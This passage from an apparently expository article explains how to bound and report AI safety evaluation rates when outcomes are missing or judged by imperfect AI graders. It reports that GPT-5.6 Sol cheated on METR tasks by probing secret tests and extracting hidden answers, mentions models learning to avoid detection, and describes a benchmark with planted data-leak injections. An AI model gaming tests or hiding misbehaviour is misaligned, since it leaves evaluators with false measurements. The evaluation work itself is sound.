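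An interval can contain the true rate and still miss part of the range between the bounds. If the true bounds are 4% and 14% and the true rate is 6%, an interval from 4.5% to 15% contains the true rate but misses the bottom of the range. Any interval that contains the whole range also contains the true rate. Imbens and Manski conclude that an interval always covers the true rate at least as often as it covers the range, so an evaluator who cares only about the true rate can report a shorter interval than one who wants to cover the range. Earlier methods were designed to cover the whole range.

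Stoye (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Interval Identified Parameters*, argues that the choice depends on whether the analyst thinks there is a definite true value that better measurement could reveal. If there is, it makes sense to try to cover that value. If the range is all that anyone could ever learn, trying to cover one point inside it makes less sense. For survey questions that people decline to answer, Stoye leans towards covering the true value, because a person's income or age is a matter of fact and other records sometimes contain it. Many unresolved runs are similar, because the agent either sent the confidential file or didn't, even if the log doesn't show which.

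Covering the whole range is still useful when readers disagree, as when the developer reports 4% and the critic reports 14%. A 95% interval for the range contains both ends in at least 95% of repeated tests. With a 95% interval for the true rate, only the correct value has that guarantee.

### How many standard errors to add

Imbens and Manski's interval for the true rate runs from

lower end − C × (standard error of the lower end)

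to

upper end + C × (standard error of the upper end),

where C solves

Φ(C + width / larger standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95.

The width is the distance between the bounds, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

To see where the equation comes from, suppose that every unresolved run was safe, so the true rate is exactly at the lower bound. The interval misses this rate if its lower limit is too high, which happens with probability Φ(−C), or if its upper limit falls below the lower bound. The second kind of miss requires the upper estimate to be too low by the full width between the bounds plus C standard errors. In the example, the width alone is about nine standard errors, so this practically never happens. The evaluator can therefore let the lower limit be too high in 5% of tests, which makes C equal to 1.645. The same argument applies in reverse if every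 unresolved run was harmful.

If no runs are unresolved, the two bounds coincide and the interval can miss on either side. The 5% then has to be split into 2.5% for each side, which gives the usual 1.96. Between these extremes C falls quickly. The table keeps 40 harmful runs out of 1,000 and varies the number that reviewers could not resolve:

| Unresolved runs | Width in standard errors | C |
|---|---|---|
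| 0 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.78 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.68 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 1.645 |

For the 100 unresolved runs in the example, the combined interval is about 3.0% to 15.8%. An evaluator who wants to cover the whole range extends both ends by 1.96 standard errors and gets about 2.8% to 16.2%. The shorter interval would contain the whole range in only about 90% of tests, because each end has a 5% chance of falling short.

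The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. If half of the unresolved runs were harmful, the true rate would be 9%, far from both bounds, and the interval would contain it in almost every test. Coverage drops to 95% only when the true rate lies at one of the bounds.

It often makes little practical difference whether the interval is meant to cover the true value or the whole range of possible values. In Stoye's example, a survey asked 3,860 workers for the percent chance that they would lose their job in the next year. The average answer was 14.8%, but 172 people did not answer. Counting the missing answers as all 0% or all 100% gives bounds of 14.1% and 18.6% on the average. The 95% interval for the true average is 13.5% to 19.3%, and the one for the whole range is 13.4% to 19.5%.

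### When nearly every outcome is known

C is 1.645 for any test with a noticeable share of unresolved runs, but this value is too small when the width is close to zero. If reviewers resolve all 1,000 runs, an interval that uses 1.645 has a 5% chance of missing on each side, so its coverage is 90%.

Using a fixed 1.645 can also narrow the interval when the evaluator loses information. With all 1,000 runs resolved and 40 of them harmful, the standard interval, which uses 1.96, is 2.43 percentage points wide. If reviewers then lose the logs of three safe runs, and the evaluator switches to 1.645 because those outcomes are missing, the interval narrows to 2.37 points. The equation instead gives a C of 1.78, which correctly widens the interval to 2.54 points.

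Running more tests does not remove the problem. For any given share of unresolved runs, the coverage of the fixed method approaches 95% as the number of runs grows. But however many runs there are, coverage is still close to 90% for some smaller share. Imbens and Manski therefore chose the equation for C so that coverage approaches 95% *uniformly*, meaning at all widths together.

The equation uses the true width, but the evaluator has only an estimate of it. Stoye found that substituting the estimate is safe only if it is unusually precise when the true width is close to zero, a condition that Imbens and Manski had left implicit. The estimated share of unresolved runs meets this condition because its variance, p(1 − p)/n, shrinks towards zero as the true share p does. If reviewers can resolve every run, the estimated width is always zero. Stoye showed that the condition holds more generally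 when the estimates of the two ends are approximately normal and the upper one can never fall below the lower one.

If the lower and upper bounds come from different data, such as tests at two laboratories, the lower estimate could exceed the upper one by chance. For such cases, Stoye proposed treating the width as zero whenever its estimate is below a small threshold, which errs towards a longer interval. He also let the two ends have different multipliers that depend on how their errors are correlated. If the estimates cross by a wide enough margin, the interval is empty. Stoye presented this as a useful sign that some assumption was wrong, though he later admitted that not all of his referees were convinced.

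An interval that is almost empty is arguably worse, because it looks very precise. Stoye (2021), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, offers a remedy that needs little calculation. For 95% coverage with independent estimates, the steps are:

1. Extend the lower and upper estimates outwards by 1.64 standard errors each.
2. Average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, and go 1.96 of the average's own standard errors to either side.
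3. Report everything that lies in either interval.

Neither interval is valid alone, but their failures are correlated so that together they reach 95% coverage. Stoye discovered this by simulation. The multiplier of 1.64 also works for estimates with a correlation of up to about 0.8. Above that, the multiplier has to rise, reaching 1.96 at a correlation of 1.

An evaluator with unresolved runs doesn't need this method. Stoye says the Imbens and Manski interval is valid for most bounds that result from missing data, and urges users to work out which case they are in before they see any results.

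### Three kinds of coverage

Vansteelandt, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2006), in *Ignorance and Uncertainty Regions as Inferential Tools in a Sensitivity Analysis*, reached a mathematically equivalent interval for the true rate independently. They also gave names to the possible targets and added a less demanding one. Applied to the example of the AI agent, their definitions give these 95% intervals:

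| Coverage | What must reach 95% | Multiplier | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The chance that the interval contains the whole identification interval | 1.96 | 2.8% to 16.2% |
| Pointwise | The chance that it contains the true rate, wherever that lies within the bounds | 1.645 | 3.0% to 15.8% |
| Weak | The average share of the identification interval that it contains | 0.24 | 3.9% to 14.3% |

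The weak interval is hardly wider than the bounds. Rates in the middle are always inside it, and even the unextended interval from 4% to 14% would contain about 93% of the true range on average. But if every unresolved run was harmful, the true rate would be at the upper bound, and the weak interval would contain it in only about 59% of tests. Weak coverage is therefore a poor basis for a safety claim, because an error would be most serious at the upper end.

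Vansteelandt and colleagues checked all three intervals on 10,000 simulated datasets of 787 observations, with just under 5% of the outcomes missing. Coverage was 94.8% for the pointwise interval, 94.9% for the strong interval, and 95.5% for the weak interval, which slightly exceeded its target. The strong interval was on average 8% longer than the pointwise one.

The sample size came from a study of HIV among pregnant women near Nairobi in 1996. Of 787 blood samples, 52 tested positive, 699 tested negative and 36 gave no usable result. The bounds on the share with HIV are 6.6% and 11.2%, and the 95% pointwise interval runs from 5.15% to 13.0%. Physicians on the study considered 25% a safe overestimate of the HIV rate among the women without a result. With that limit, the upper bound falls to 7.8% and the pointwise interval becomes 5.3% to 9.5%.

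Vansteelandt and colleagues calculated this last interval on the log-odds scale, where the normal approximation is better for small proportions, and then converted it back. For the AI agent, the same step changes the interval only slightly, from 3.0–15.8% to 3.1–15.9%. The step would matter more in a test with only a few harmful runs.

### Redrawing both ends

The standard error formulas assume independent runs. When an agent attempts each task several times, or the bounds come from a more complicated calculation, the evaluator can bootstrap the margins instead. The resamples must include the unresolved runs, because the upper end of the interval depends on how many runs are unresolved.

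Horowitz and Manski proposed a bootstrap of this kind in 2000, and Lu, Zhang and Ding (2019), in *Sharp bounds on the relative treatment effect for ordinal outcomes*, give its formula. For the AI agent, the steps are:

1. Draw 1,000 runs with replacement from all 1,000, keeping the labels "safe", "harmful" and "unresolved".
2. Calculate the lower and upper bounds from the redrawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
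4. Find the smallest margin that, when added at both ends of each redrawn interval, makes 95% of them contain the original 4% to 14%.
5. Extend the original interval by that margin at both ends.

The margin is about 1.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 2.2% to 15.8%. Like the 2.8% to 16.2% interval, it is meant to cover the whole range. It extends lower because it uses the same margin at both ends, and 1.8 points is almost three standard errors at the lower end.

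A simpler version takes the 2.5th percentile of the redrawn lower bounds and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ones, which again gives about 2.8% to 16.2%. The 5th and 95th percentiles give about 3.0% to 15.8%, but these have the same fault as a fixed 1.645 when the width is close to zero. If the runs are grouped by task, the evaluator redraws whole tasks, including their unresolved runs. For independent cases, the extra computing may not help. Vansteelandt and colleagues found no improvement from the bootstrap in the HIV study.

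Lu and colleagues applied the method to 158 patients with cancer of the cardia, where the oesophagus meets the stomach, to compare hospitals that treated many such patients with hospitals that treated few. They wanted to estimate the chance that a patient would survive longer at a high-volume hospital minus the chance of surviving longer at a low-volume one. Nobody can observe the same patient in both, so the data give only bounds, which were 5.5 and 18.3 percentage points after the researchers ruled out a negative association between the two outcomes. Both bounds favour the high-volume hospitals, but the 95% bootstrap interval runs from −13.7 to 37.5 points, so the study does not establish which kind of hospital is better. Reporting only the bounds could easily have led readers to conclude that high-volume hospitals are better.

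### One interval from a prior

A Bayesian analyst would combine the two uncertainties differently, by putting a prior distribution on u, the harm rate among unresolved runs. The worst-case bounds include the possibility that all 100 unresolved runs ended in harm, which someone who has read hundreds of similar logs may consider absurd. A fixed limit, like the physicians' 25%, makes some use of such knowledge, but it places no restriction on 24% and rules out 26% completely. A prior can make high values gradually less plausible. The analysis also produces a single credible interval, which has the direct probability meaning that most readers want. Vansteelandt and colleagues call this kind of analysis attractive when researchers have strong scientific beliefs about the missing outcomes.

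Suppose two analysts try this on the 1,000 runs. One has no opinion about the unresolved runs and uses a flat prior, under which every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The other has seen many truncated logs and expects about 5% of these runs to be harmful. Her prior is a Beta(2, 38) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and puts 95% of its probability between 0.6% and 13.5%. Both analysts repeatedly draw a value of u from the prior, draw plausible shares of harmful and unresolved runs given the counts, and add u times the unresolved share to the harmful share. They then take the middle 95% of the results. The last column of the table shows what happens with a hundred times as many runs and the same shares:

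| Prior for u | Mean harm rate | 95% interval, 1,000 runs | 95% interval, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 9.0% | 4.0% to 14.4% | 4.25% to 13.75% |
| Informed, about 5% | 4.5% | 3.2% to 6.0% | 4.0% to 5.4% |

The two analysts never converge, however much data they collect, because the counts carry no information about u and Bayes' rule leaves each analyst's distribution for u unchanged. In most Bayesian analyses, by contrast, the prior matters less as data accumulate, and analysts who start from different priors end up close together. Here, the additional 99,000 runs remove most of the sampling uncertainty but do not reduce the disagreement. If 30% of the unresolved runs were harmful, the true harm rate would be 7%. The informed analyst's interval already excludes 7% at 1,000 runs, and excludes it by a wider margin with more data.

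Adding data sometimes shifts the distribution for u, but the shift may come from an assumption in the prior. If the prior links u to the harm rate among resolved runs, for instance by assuming that they are similar, new resolved runs will shift the estimates of both without testing the link. Vansteelandt and colleagues warn about the same effect in models with a fixed mathematical form. In the HIV study, a simple formula for how risk changes with age could make it appear possible to estimate how the missing results differ from the others. That information would come from the formula, which analysts usually choose for convenience.

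### What the percentiles leave out

The percentile interval from a flat prior is not a substitute for an interval that covers the whole range between the bounds, even though the prior may look neutral. Chen, Christensen and Tamer (2015), in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets*, tested this in a simulation with missing yes-or-no outcomes. They generated 5,000 samples for each design, with sample sizes of 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 cases. The true rate was 50% among both the observed and the unobserved cases. They set the missing share to 1/√n (10% at 100 cases and 3.2% at 1,000) so that the width of the identification interval stayed in proportion to the sampling error. For each sample, they drew 10,000 values from the posterior distribution under a flat prior and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the rate.

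These nominal 90% intervals contained the whole identification interval only about 66% of the time, at every sample size. When Chen and colleagues doubled the missing share, the figure fell to about 40%. With no missing outcomes, it was close to 90%. The posterior draws were spread almost evenly across the identification interval, so taking the middle 90% of them leaves out part of the interval at each end. The wider the identification interval is relative to the sampling error, the more reliably both ends of the 90% interval fall inside it. In the example with 100,000 runs, the flat prior's interval excludes both 4% and 14%, although both rates fit the data as well as any rate between them.

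Part of the shortfall comes from judging the intervals by whether they cover the whole range rather than just the true rate. A method designed to cover only the true rate, which Chen and colleagues ran for comparison, also contained the whole range less than 90% of the time, and about 80% in the design with the smaller missing share. The percentile intervals contained it much less often. But the true rate in the simulation was always in the middle of the range, where a percentile interval is least likely to miss it. The results therefore show that these intervals are unreliable for the range, but not how often they miss the true rate.

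Chen and colleagues also cite Moon and Schorfheide, who showed more generally in 2012 that Bayesian intervals built from the most probable values can fall short of their nominal coverage in partially identified models. Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that still uses posterior draws but ranks values by how well they fit the data instead of how often they come up. All the rates inside the identification interval can fit equally well, so the method includes or excludes them together. In the same simulation, this method's coverage was between 91% and 92%.

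An evaluator who has good evidence about similar runs should still use it, and a prior is a precise way to state it. But readers need to see the prior for u separately, because it will determine most of the answer however long the test runs. Vansteelandt and colleagues decided against averaging over the extremes in their method, partly because averaging is risky when analysts have to consider that the risk may be high. In a safety test, the extreme is the case in which the unresolved runs are the dangerous ones.

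### What the combined interval hides

The interval from 3.0% to 15.8% is valid in Imbens and Manski's sense and needs no assumption about the unresolved runs, but a reader who sees only its endpoints cannot tell why it is so wide. Suppose another evaluator ran the agent 84 times, resolved every run and found 8 of them harmful. The ordinary 95% interval for that test is almost the same, 3.2% to 15.8%. All of its width comes from sampling, whereas in the test of 1,000 runs, 10 of the 12.8 percentage points come from the unresolved outcomes.

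The evaluator with 84 runs needs more runs, while the one with 1,000 would gain more from recovering missing outcomes. If the latter did another 9,000 runs and found the same shares, its combined interval would narrow only to 3.7% to 14.6%. If reviewers instead recovered 60 of the 100 missing outcomes, as in the earlier example, it would narrow to 3.5% to 10.1%.

The balance can also shift within one study. In the HIV data, the missing results account for more than half of the pointwise interval's width if the analyst assumes nothing about them, but only about a quarter if the analyst accepts the physicians' limit of 25%. In the second case, most of the rest is sampling error. Vansteelandt and colleagues recommend keeping the two parts separate because researchers planning a study have to decide whether to spend money on more subjects or on tracing those whose results are missing.

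## Which outcomes do AI safety evaluations leave unobserved?

In the example, the reviewers know which 100 runs they could not resolve. Evaluators of real AI systems often have to work out which outcomes are missing, because a run can end with a clear score and still not show what they wanted to know. METR, which tests AI models independently of their developers, had this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

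METR summarises a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs, not how long the model takes. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates this time for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

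GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the horizon depended heavily on how it scored those runs:

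| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each interval covers only the sampling uncertainty under one treatment of the cheating runs. The first ends at 40 hours, well below the estimates from the other two treatments. The second extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust and regards all horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

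### Whether failure and success bracket the honest result

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators don't observe whether it would have solved the task honestly. That outcome is missing if the estimand is what the model can do by legitimate means. If the estimand is instead how often the model completes tasks within the rules, a cheating run counts as a failure and no outcome is missing.

For the first estimand, each cheating run would have either succeeded or failed without cheating. Counting all these runs as failures and then all as successes gives worst-case bounds on the success rate for a single task, provided that METR found all the cheating. The same calculation may not bound the time horizon, because the time horizon is a point on a fitted curve and extra successes do not always raise it.

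Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of task length crosses 50% at about 30 hours. If the evaluator rescores some of the one-hour runs as failures, lowering that success rate to 80%, the curve flattens and crosses 50% at about 50 hours. The highest possible horizon may therefore come from counting cheating as failure on short tasks and as success on long ones. This would matter little if GPT-5.6 Sol cheated mainly on long tasks. In any case, "over 270 hours" can hardly serve as the upper end of the range, since METR's tasks cannot measure horizons anywhere near that long.

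The lower figure, 11.3 hours, could still be too high because reviewers may miss some cheating. METR searches for cheating with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs. If they wrongly flag an honest success, the true result still lies between the two extremes, because one counts the run as a failure and the other counts it as a success. If they miss a cheating run, all three treatments count it as a success, although the model might have failed honestly. METR gives no estimate of how much cheating its reviewers miss. Fewer detections in future would not necessarily mean less cheating. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

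A model's recorded failures can also mislead if the estimand is what the model could do with the best available tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a cybersecurity benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

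METR could recover some of the missing outcomes by fixing the bugs that the model exploited and rerunning those tasks. It instead based its assessment on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research.

### When an AI judge grades the agent

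Because expert reviewers are expensive, many evaluators use a second language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. The judge makes mistakes, so its verdict is only evidence about the outcome. The outcome itself remains unobserved, although the data appear complete because every run has a verdict.

Two numbers describe those mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and *specificity* is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. They determine the judged success rate:

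judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

An evaluator who has measured both numbers on a sample with expert labels can solve for the true rate:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction for a judge's errors in 1978, for medical screening tests. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 55% of an agent's runs, the corrected pass rate is (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 50%.

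When harms are rare, the corrected harm rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity, the share of safe runs it clears. Suppose an AI judge produced the 40 harm verdicts among the 900 resolved runs in the example, and that it catches 80% of harmful runs. If it clears 99% of safe runs, the corrected harm rate is 4.4%, about the same as the uncorrected rate. If it clears 97%, the corrected rate is 1.9%, because about two thirds of the 40 verdicts would be false alarms. If it clears 95%, the formula gives a negative rate. The evaluator therefore has to know the specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes many expert labels.

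### Error rates that change from agent to agent

Evaluators usually measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every agent. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show how this can go wrong. They cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a public dataset with both expert labels and AI verdicts on agents that use the web. It found that three judges recognised far fewer of the successes when an agent's *trajectory*, its record of actions and results, was long:

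| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third of trajectories | Sensitivity, long or capped third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

Correcting each agent's success rate with error rates from the other agents still left errors ranging from −18.6 to +9.7 percentage points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis and caution that length alone may not explain the drop.

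They derive the error that remains after the correction. Write θ for an agent's true success rate, s₀ and t₀ for the sensitivity and specificity that the evaluator measured, and s and t for their values on this agent's own runs. With enough data, the corrected rate is off by

[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

Suppose an evaluator measures GPT-4o's sensitivity on short trajectories, where it is 88.4%, and then uses GPT-4o to grade an agent whose trajectories are all long, where its sensitivity is 36.4%. If specificity is 90% for both lengths and the agent succeeds half the time, correcting with the short-trajectory sensitivity gives an estimated success rate of 17%. The ranking of two agents reverses if the difference between their estimation errors favours the weaker agent by more than the true difference in their success rates.

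Asking the judge several times may not help. If each call has a 36% chance of recognising a success on a long trajectory, a majority of three independent calls recognises it only 30% of the time. On short trajectories, the same vote raises the chance from 88% to 96%, so the gap between short and long trajectories widens.

Ameur and colleagues measured how much bias this can cause by repeating an evaluation 250 times on a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents. The correction used the exact average error rates from the calibration data, so any bias came from applying those rates to agents with different trajectories. The largest bias for any agent was 24.5 percentage points. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and the corrected rates never ranked all four agents correctly.

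### Runs on which nobody has checked the judge

If experts have not labelled any runs of a certain kind, the evaluator cannot know how often the judge is wrong about them. Ameur and colleagues apply worst-case bounds to those runs. In a constructed example with four groups of runs, the groups with known error rates contribute 44.5 percentage points to the agent's success rate. The remaining 20% of runs can add between 0 and 20 points, so the overall rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%.

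Applying the judge's error rates from short trajectories to all runs gives an estimate of 43.1%. Like the complete-case estimate from Slovenia, this estimate is incompatible with the data. It could be correct only if the unchecked runs had a negative success rate.

Sorting runs into finer groups makes the error rates more accurate within each group, but leaves more groups without enough labels. In one simulation, Ameur and colleagues used 48 groups, defined by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. With 600 expert labels, an average of only 21% of an agent's runs fell into groups that met this requirement. With 4,800 labels, the share rose to 80%, but the average error of the corrected rate was still 7.7 percentage points.

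In theory, three AI judges can replace expert labels if their mistakes are independent among runs of the same type and outcome, because the success rate can then be calculated from their pattern of agreement. But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, and in the AgentRewardBench data two of the three judges share an underlying model. In a simulation with shared mistakes, assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2% when the true success rate was 52.5%. Allowing for the amount of dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. With real judges, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as expert labels, to decide how much dependence to allow for, because the three sets of verdicts do not determine it.

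### Random audits

Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit whenever there is a budget for human reviewers. The evaluator first predicts the outcome of every run from the judge's verdict and the features of the trajectory. Experts then label a randomly chosen part of the runs, and the evaluator corrects the average prediction:

estimate = average over all runs of [prediction + (A / audit probability) × (expert label − prediction)],

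where A is 1 for an audited run and 0 for any other. If each run has a 10% chance of an audit, each prediction error that the experts find counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar errors that nobody checked. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, although better predictions make it more precise.

In the benchmark with four agents, audits reduced the largest bias to less than 0.3 percentage points. Coverage was 93.9% when every run was equally likely to be audited, and 95.0% when runs with less predictable outcomes were more likely to be audited. In the simulation with 48 groups, auditing 12% of the runs kept the average error at about 2 points, no matter how few calibration labels there were. These results depend on selecting runs independently and at random with known probabilities, and on experts labeling them correctly.

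Evaluators also have to decide in advance when to stop the audit, or use a method that allows them to check the results repeatedly. Ameur and colleagues simulated evaluators who recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. Every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the simulations. With a *confidence sequence*, a series of wider intervals designed for continuous monitoring, every interval did so in 99.5%.

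The same study also shows how to rank agents when the evaluator has only an interval for each success rate. Ameur and colleagues place one agent above another only if its entire interval is higher, which gives each agent a range of possible ranks. In all 1,000 simulations, these ranges contained every agent's true rank. Ranking the agents by the midpoints of their intervals covered all the true ranks in only 3.7% of the simulations and never recovered the exact order.

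All these results on corrections, audits and rankings come from simulated or partly synthetic data. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that the methods still need testing on real agents with live AI judges.

An audit also needs an expert who can discover the truth. In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) study decisions whose correctness nobody observes. Their example is a coding agent that changes a user interface to increase engagement. The developer can run an experiment on some users but never directly observes the change's average effect on all of them.

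Cho and colleagues measure the evidence with *e-values*, which average at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large value counts against it. For each decision, one series of e-values tests the hypothesis that it was correct, and another tests the hypothesis that it was incorrect. Their method starts with an upper bound on the agent's quality that counts every decision as correct, then lowers it as evidence against particular decisions accumulates. It builds a lower bound in a similar way. On average, the true quality lies between the two, even if later decisions depend on earlier ones or the developer stops early because of the results.

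### Inconclusive runs in the denominator

Some benchmarks record which outcomes are missing. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks with a planted attack, such as a document with instructions to leak data. It combined five language models with four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and permissions. Each of the 20 combinations attempted each of 328 cases once, making 6,560 runs.

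A program then checked the records of each run for signs of unsafe behaviour that Zhou and colleagues had specified in advance. It found them in 4,461 runs. Another 1,971 runs were safe, and 128 were inconclusive because records were missing or something had failed. In 97 of the inconclusive runs, the system could not export the agent's files. The unsafe rate depends on how an evaluator counts the 128:

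| Treatment of inconclusive runs | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not unsafe | 4,461 / 6,560 | 68.0% |
| Drop | 4,461 / 6,432 | 69.4% |
| Count as unsafe | 4,589 / 6,560 | 70.0% |

Zhou and colleagues report 68.0%, which counts the inconclusive runs in the denominator but not the numerator. This is the lower worst-case bound. The bounds are only two percentage points apart, so the missing verdicts hardly affect the finding that unsafe behaviour was common.

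They matter more for comparisons, because the inconclusive runs are unevenly distributed. One combination had none, while another had 22 out of 328. Here are two that used the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus:

| Harness | Unsafe | Inconclusive | Rate if counted as not unsafe | Rate if dropped | Rate if counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 152 | 22 | 46.3% | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| Hermes | 168 | 1 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 51.5% |

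Claude Code has the lower unsafe rate under the first two rules and the higher one under the third. The order reverses only if at least 17 of its 22 inconclusive runs (77%) were unsafe, compared with about half of its other runs. That seems unlikely if most of the failures were technical, but the verdicts alone do not rule it out.

Evaluators can also drop inconclusive runs without appearing to. When Zhou and colleagues resumed an interrupted batch, their software kept an earlier result only if it had a conclusive safety verdict. If an evaluator repeats each case until it produces a verdict, the set of results is complete, but the estimate is still the unsafe rate among runs that can be judged, just as if the evaluator had dropped the inconclusive ones.

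Zhou and colleagues also report a rate of 75.8%, which excludes the inconclusive runs and 543 safe runs for which they could neither confirm that the agent had met the attack nor find evidence of a deliberate defence. This changes the estimand to roughly how often an agent behaves unsafely once an attack reaches it, and moves the result by almost eight points, four times as much as any treatment of the inconclusive runs. It also adds a new kind of missing information, since the records do not show whether the agent met the attack in 54 of the 543 runs. Allowing for these and the 128 inconclusive runs, the rate could be anywhere from 73.5% to 76.3%.

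### Incidents that nobody reports

Once an AI system is in use, the number of missing outcomes is often unknown as well. If users of the agent in the example reported 40 harmful runs out of a million, the developer would know that the harm rate was at least 0.004%. The other 999,960 runs would be a mixture of safe runs and unreported harmful ones. Without an outside estimate of how many harmful runs go unreported, the worst-case upper bound would be 100%.

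Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers lack a complete count of human crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cites a 2010 estimate by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, that drivers do not report 60% of crashes that damage only property to the police. Comparing all of a driverless car's crashes with police records of human crashes therefore makes human drivers look safer than they are.

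The correction can make a large difference. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles for autonomous cars, and about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the US. Adding unreported human crashes changes the comparison as follows:

| Share of human crashes that go unreported | Human crashes per million miles | Autonomous rate relative to human rate |
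|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 | 20% lower |
| 30% | 3.0 | 44% lower |
| 60% | 5.25 | 68% lower |

The last row is probably too favourable to the autonomous cars, because it applies NHTSA's figure for property-damage crashes to injury crashes as well. The rate for autonomous cars is also uncertain, because it comes from an incident database that includes near misses and software problems, which no human driver would report to the police. But if the database missed a fifth of the real incidents, the two unadjusted rates would be about equal. The incidents come from several jurisdictions, while the miles are from California alone. With only about 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.3 per million miles.

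Studies of Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, match driverless and human driving more carefully. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks in 2024. They found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues corrected for underreporting, vehicle type and road type.

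If such a correction had multiplied the human rate by 1.5, removing it would change the 80% reduction in injury crashes to 70% and the 55% reduction in police-reported crashes to 32.5%. Removing a factor of 2.5, which corresponds to NHTSA's 60%, would change the injury result to a 50% reduction and the police-reported result to a 12.5% increase. The injury result would still be a reduction after removing any factor below 5, and the police-reported result after removing any factor below 2.2. If both rates include only crashes that the police recorded, no correction is necessary, provided the police learn of the same share of each group's crashes. The shares may differ, since a company that has to report its crashes to regulators could behave differently from a driver who wants to avoid a higher insurance premium.

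In 2025, Kusano and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. Having eight times as many miles makes the estimates more precise and allows comparisons by type of crash, but it does not show how many crashes by human drivers the police never recorded.

Insurance claims can include crashes that were never reported to the police, though some people will not bother to claim for a small dent. Di Lillo and colleagues found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for driverless cars than for human drivers overall. Since police records and insurance claims both favour the driverless cars, it is harder to attribute the whole difference to underreporting.

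The choice of human benchmark can also change the conclusion. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, autonomous cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as Uber drivers, but less often than two other estimates for human drivers would predict. Waymo wrote in 2020 that such comparisons were "very challenging to perform validly". *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the types of crash that automated systems and human drivers have, instead of their crash rates, under different assumptions about which crashes the police would have recorded. This method cannot show which of the two crashes more often.

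### Behaviour that tests may never trigger

An evaluator can also miss outcomes because the conditions that produce them rarely occur in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car whose tests include very little snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

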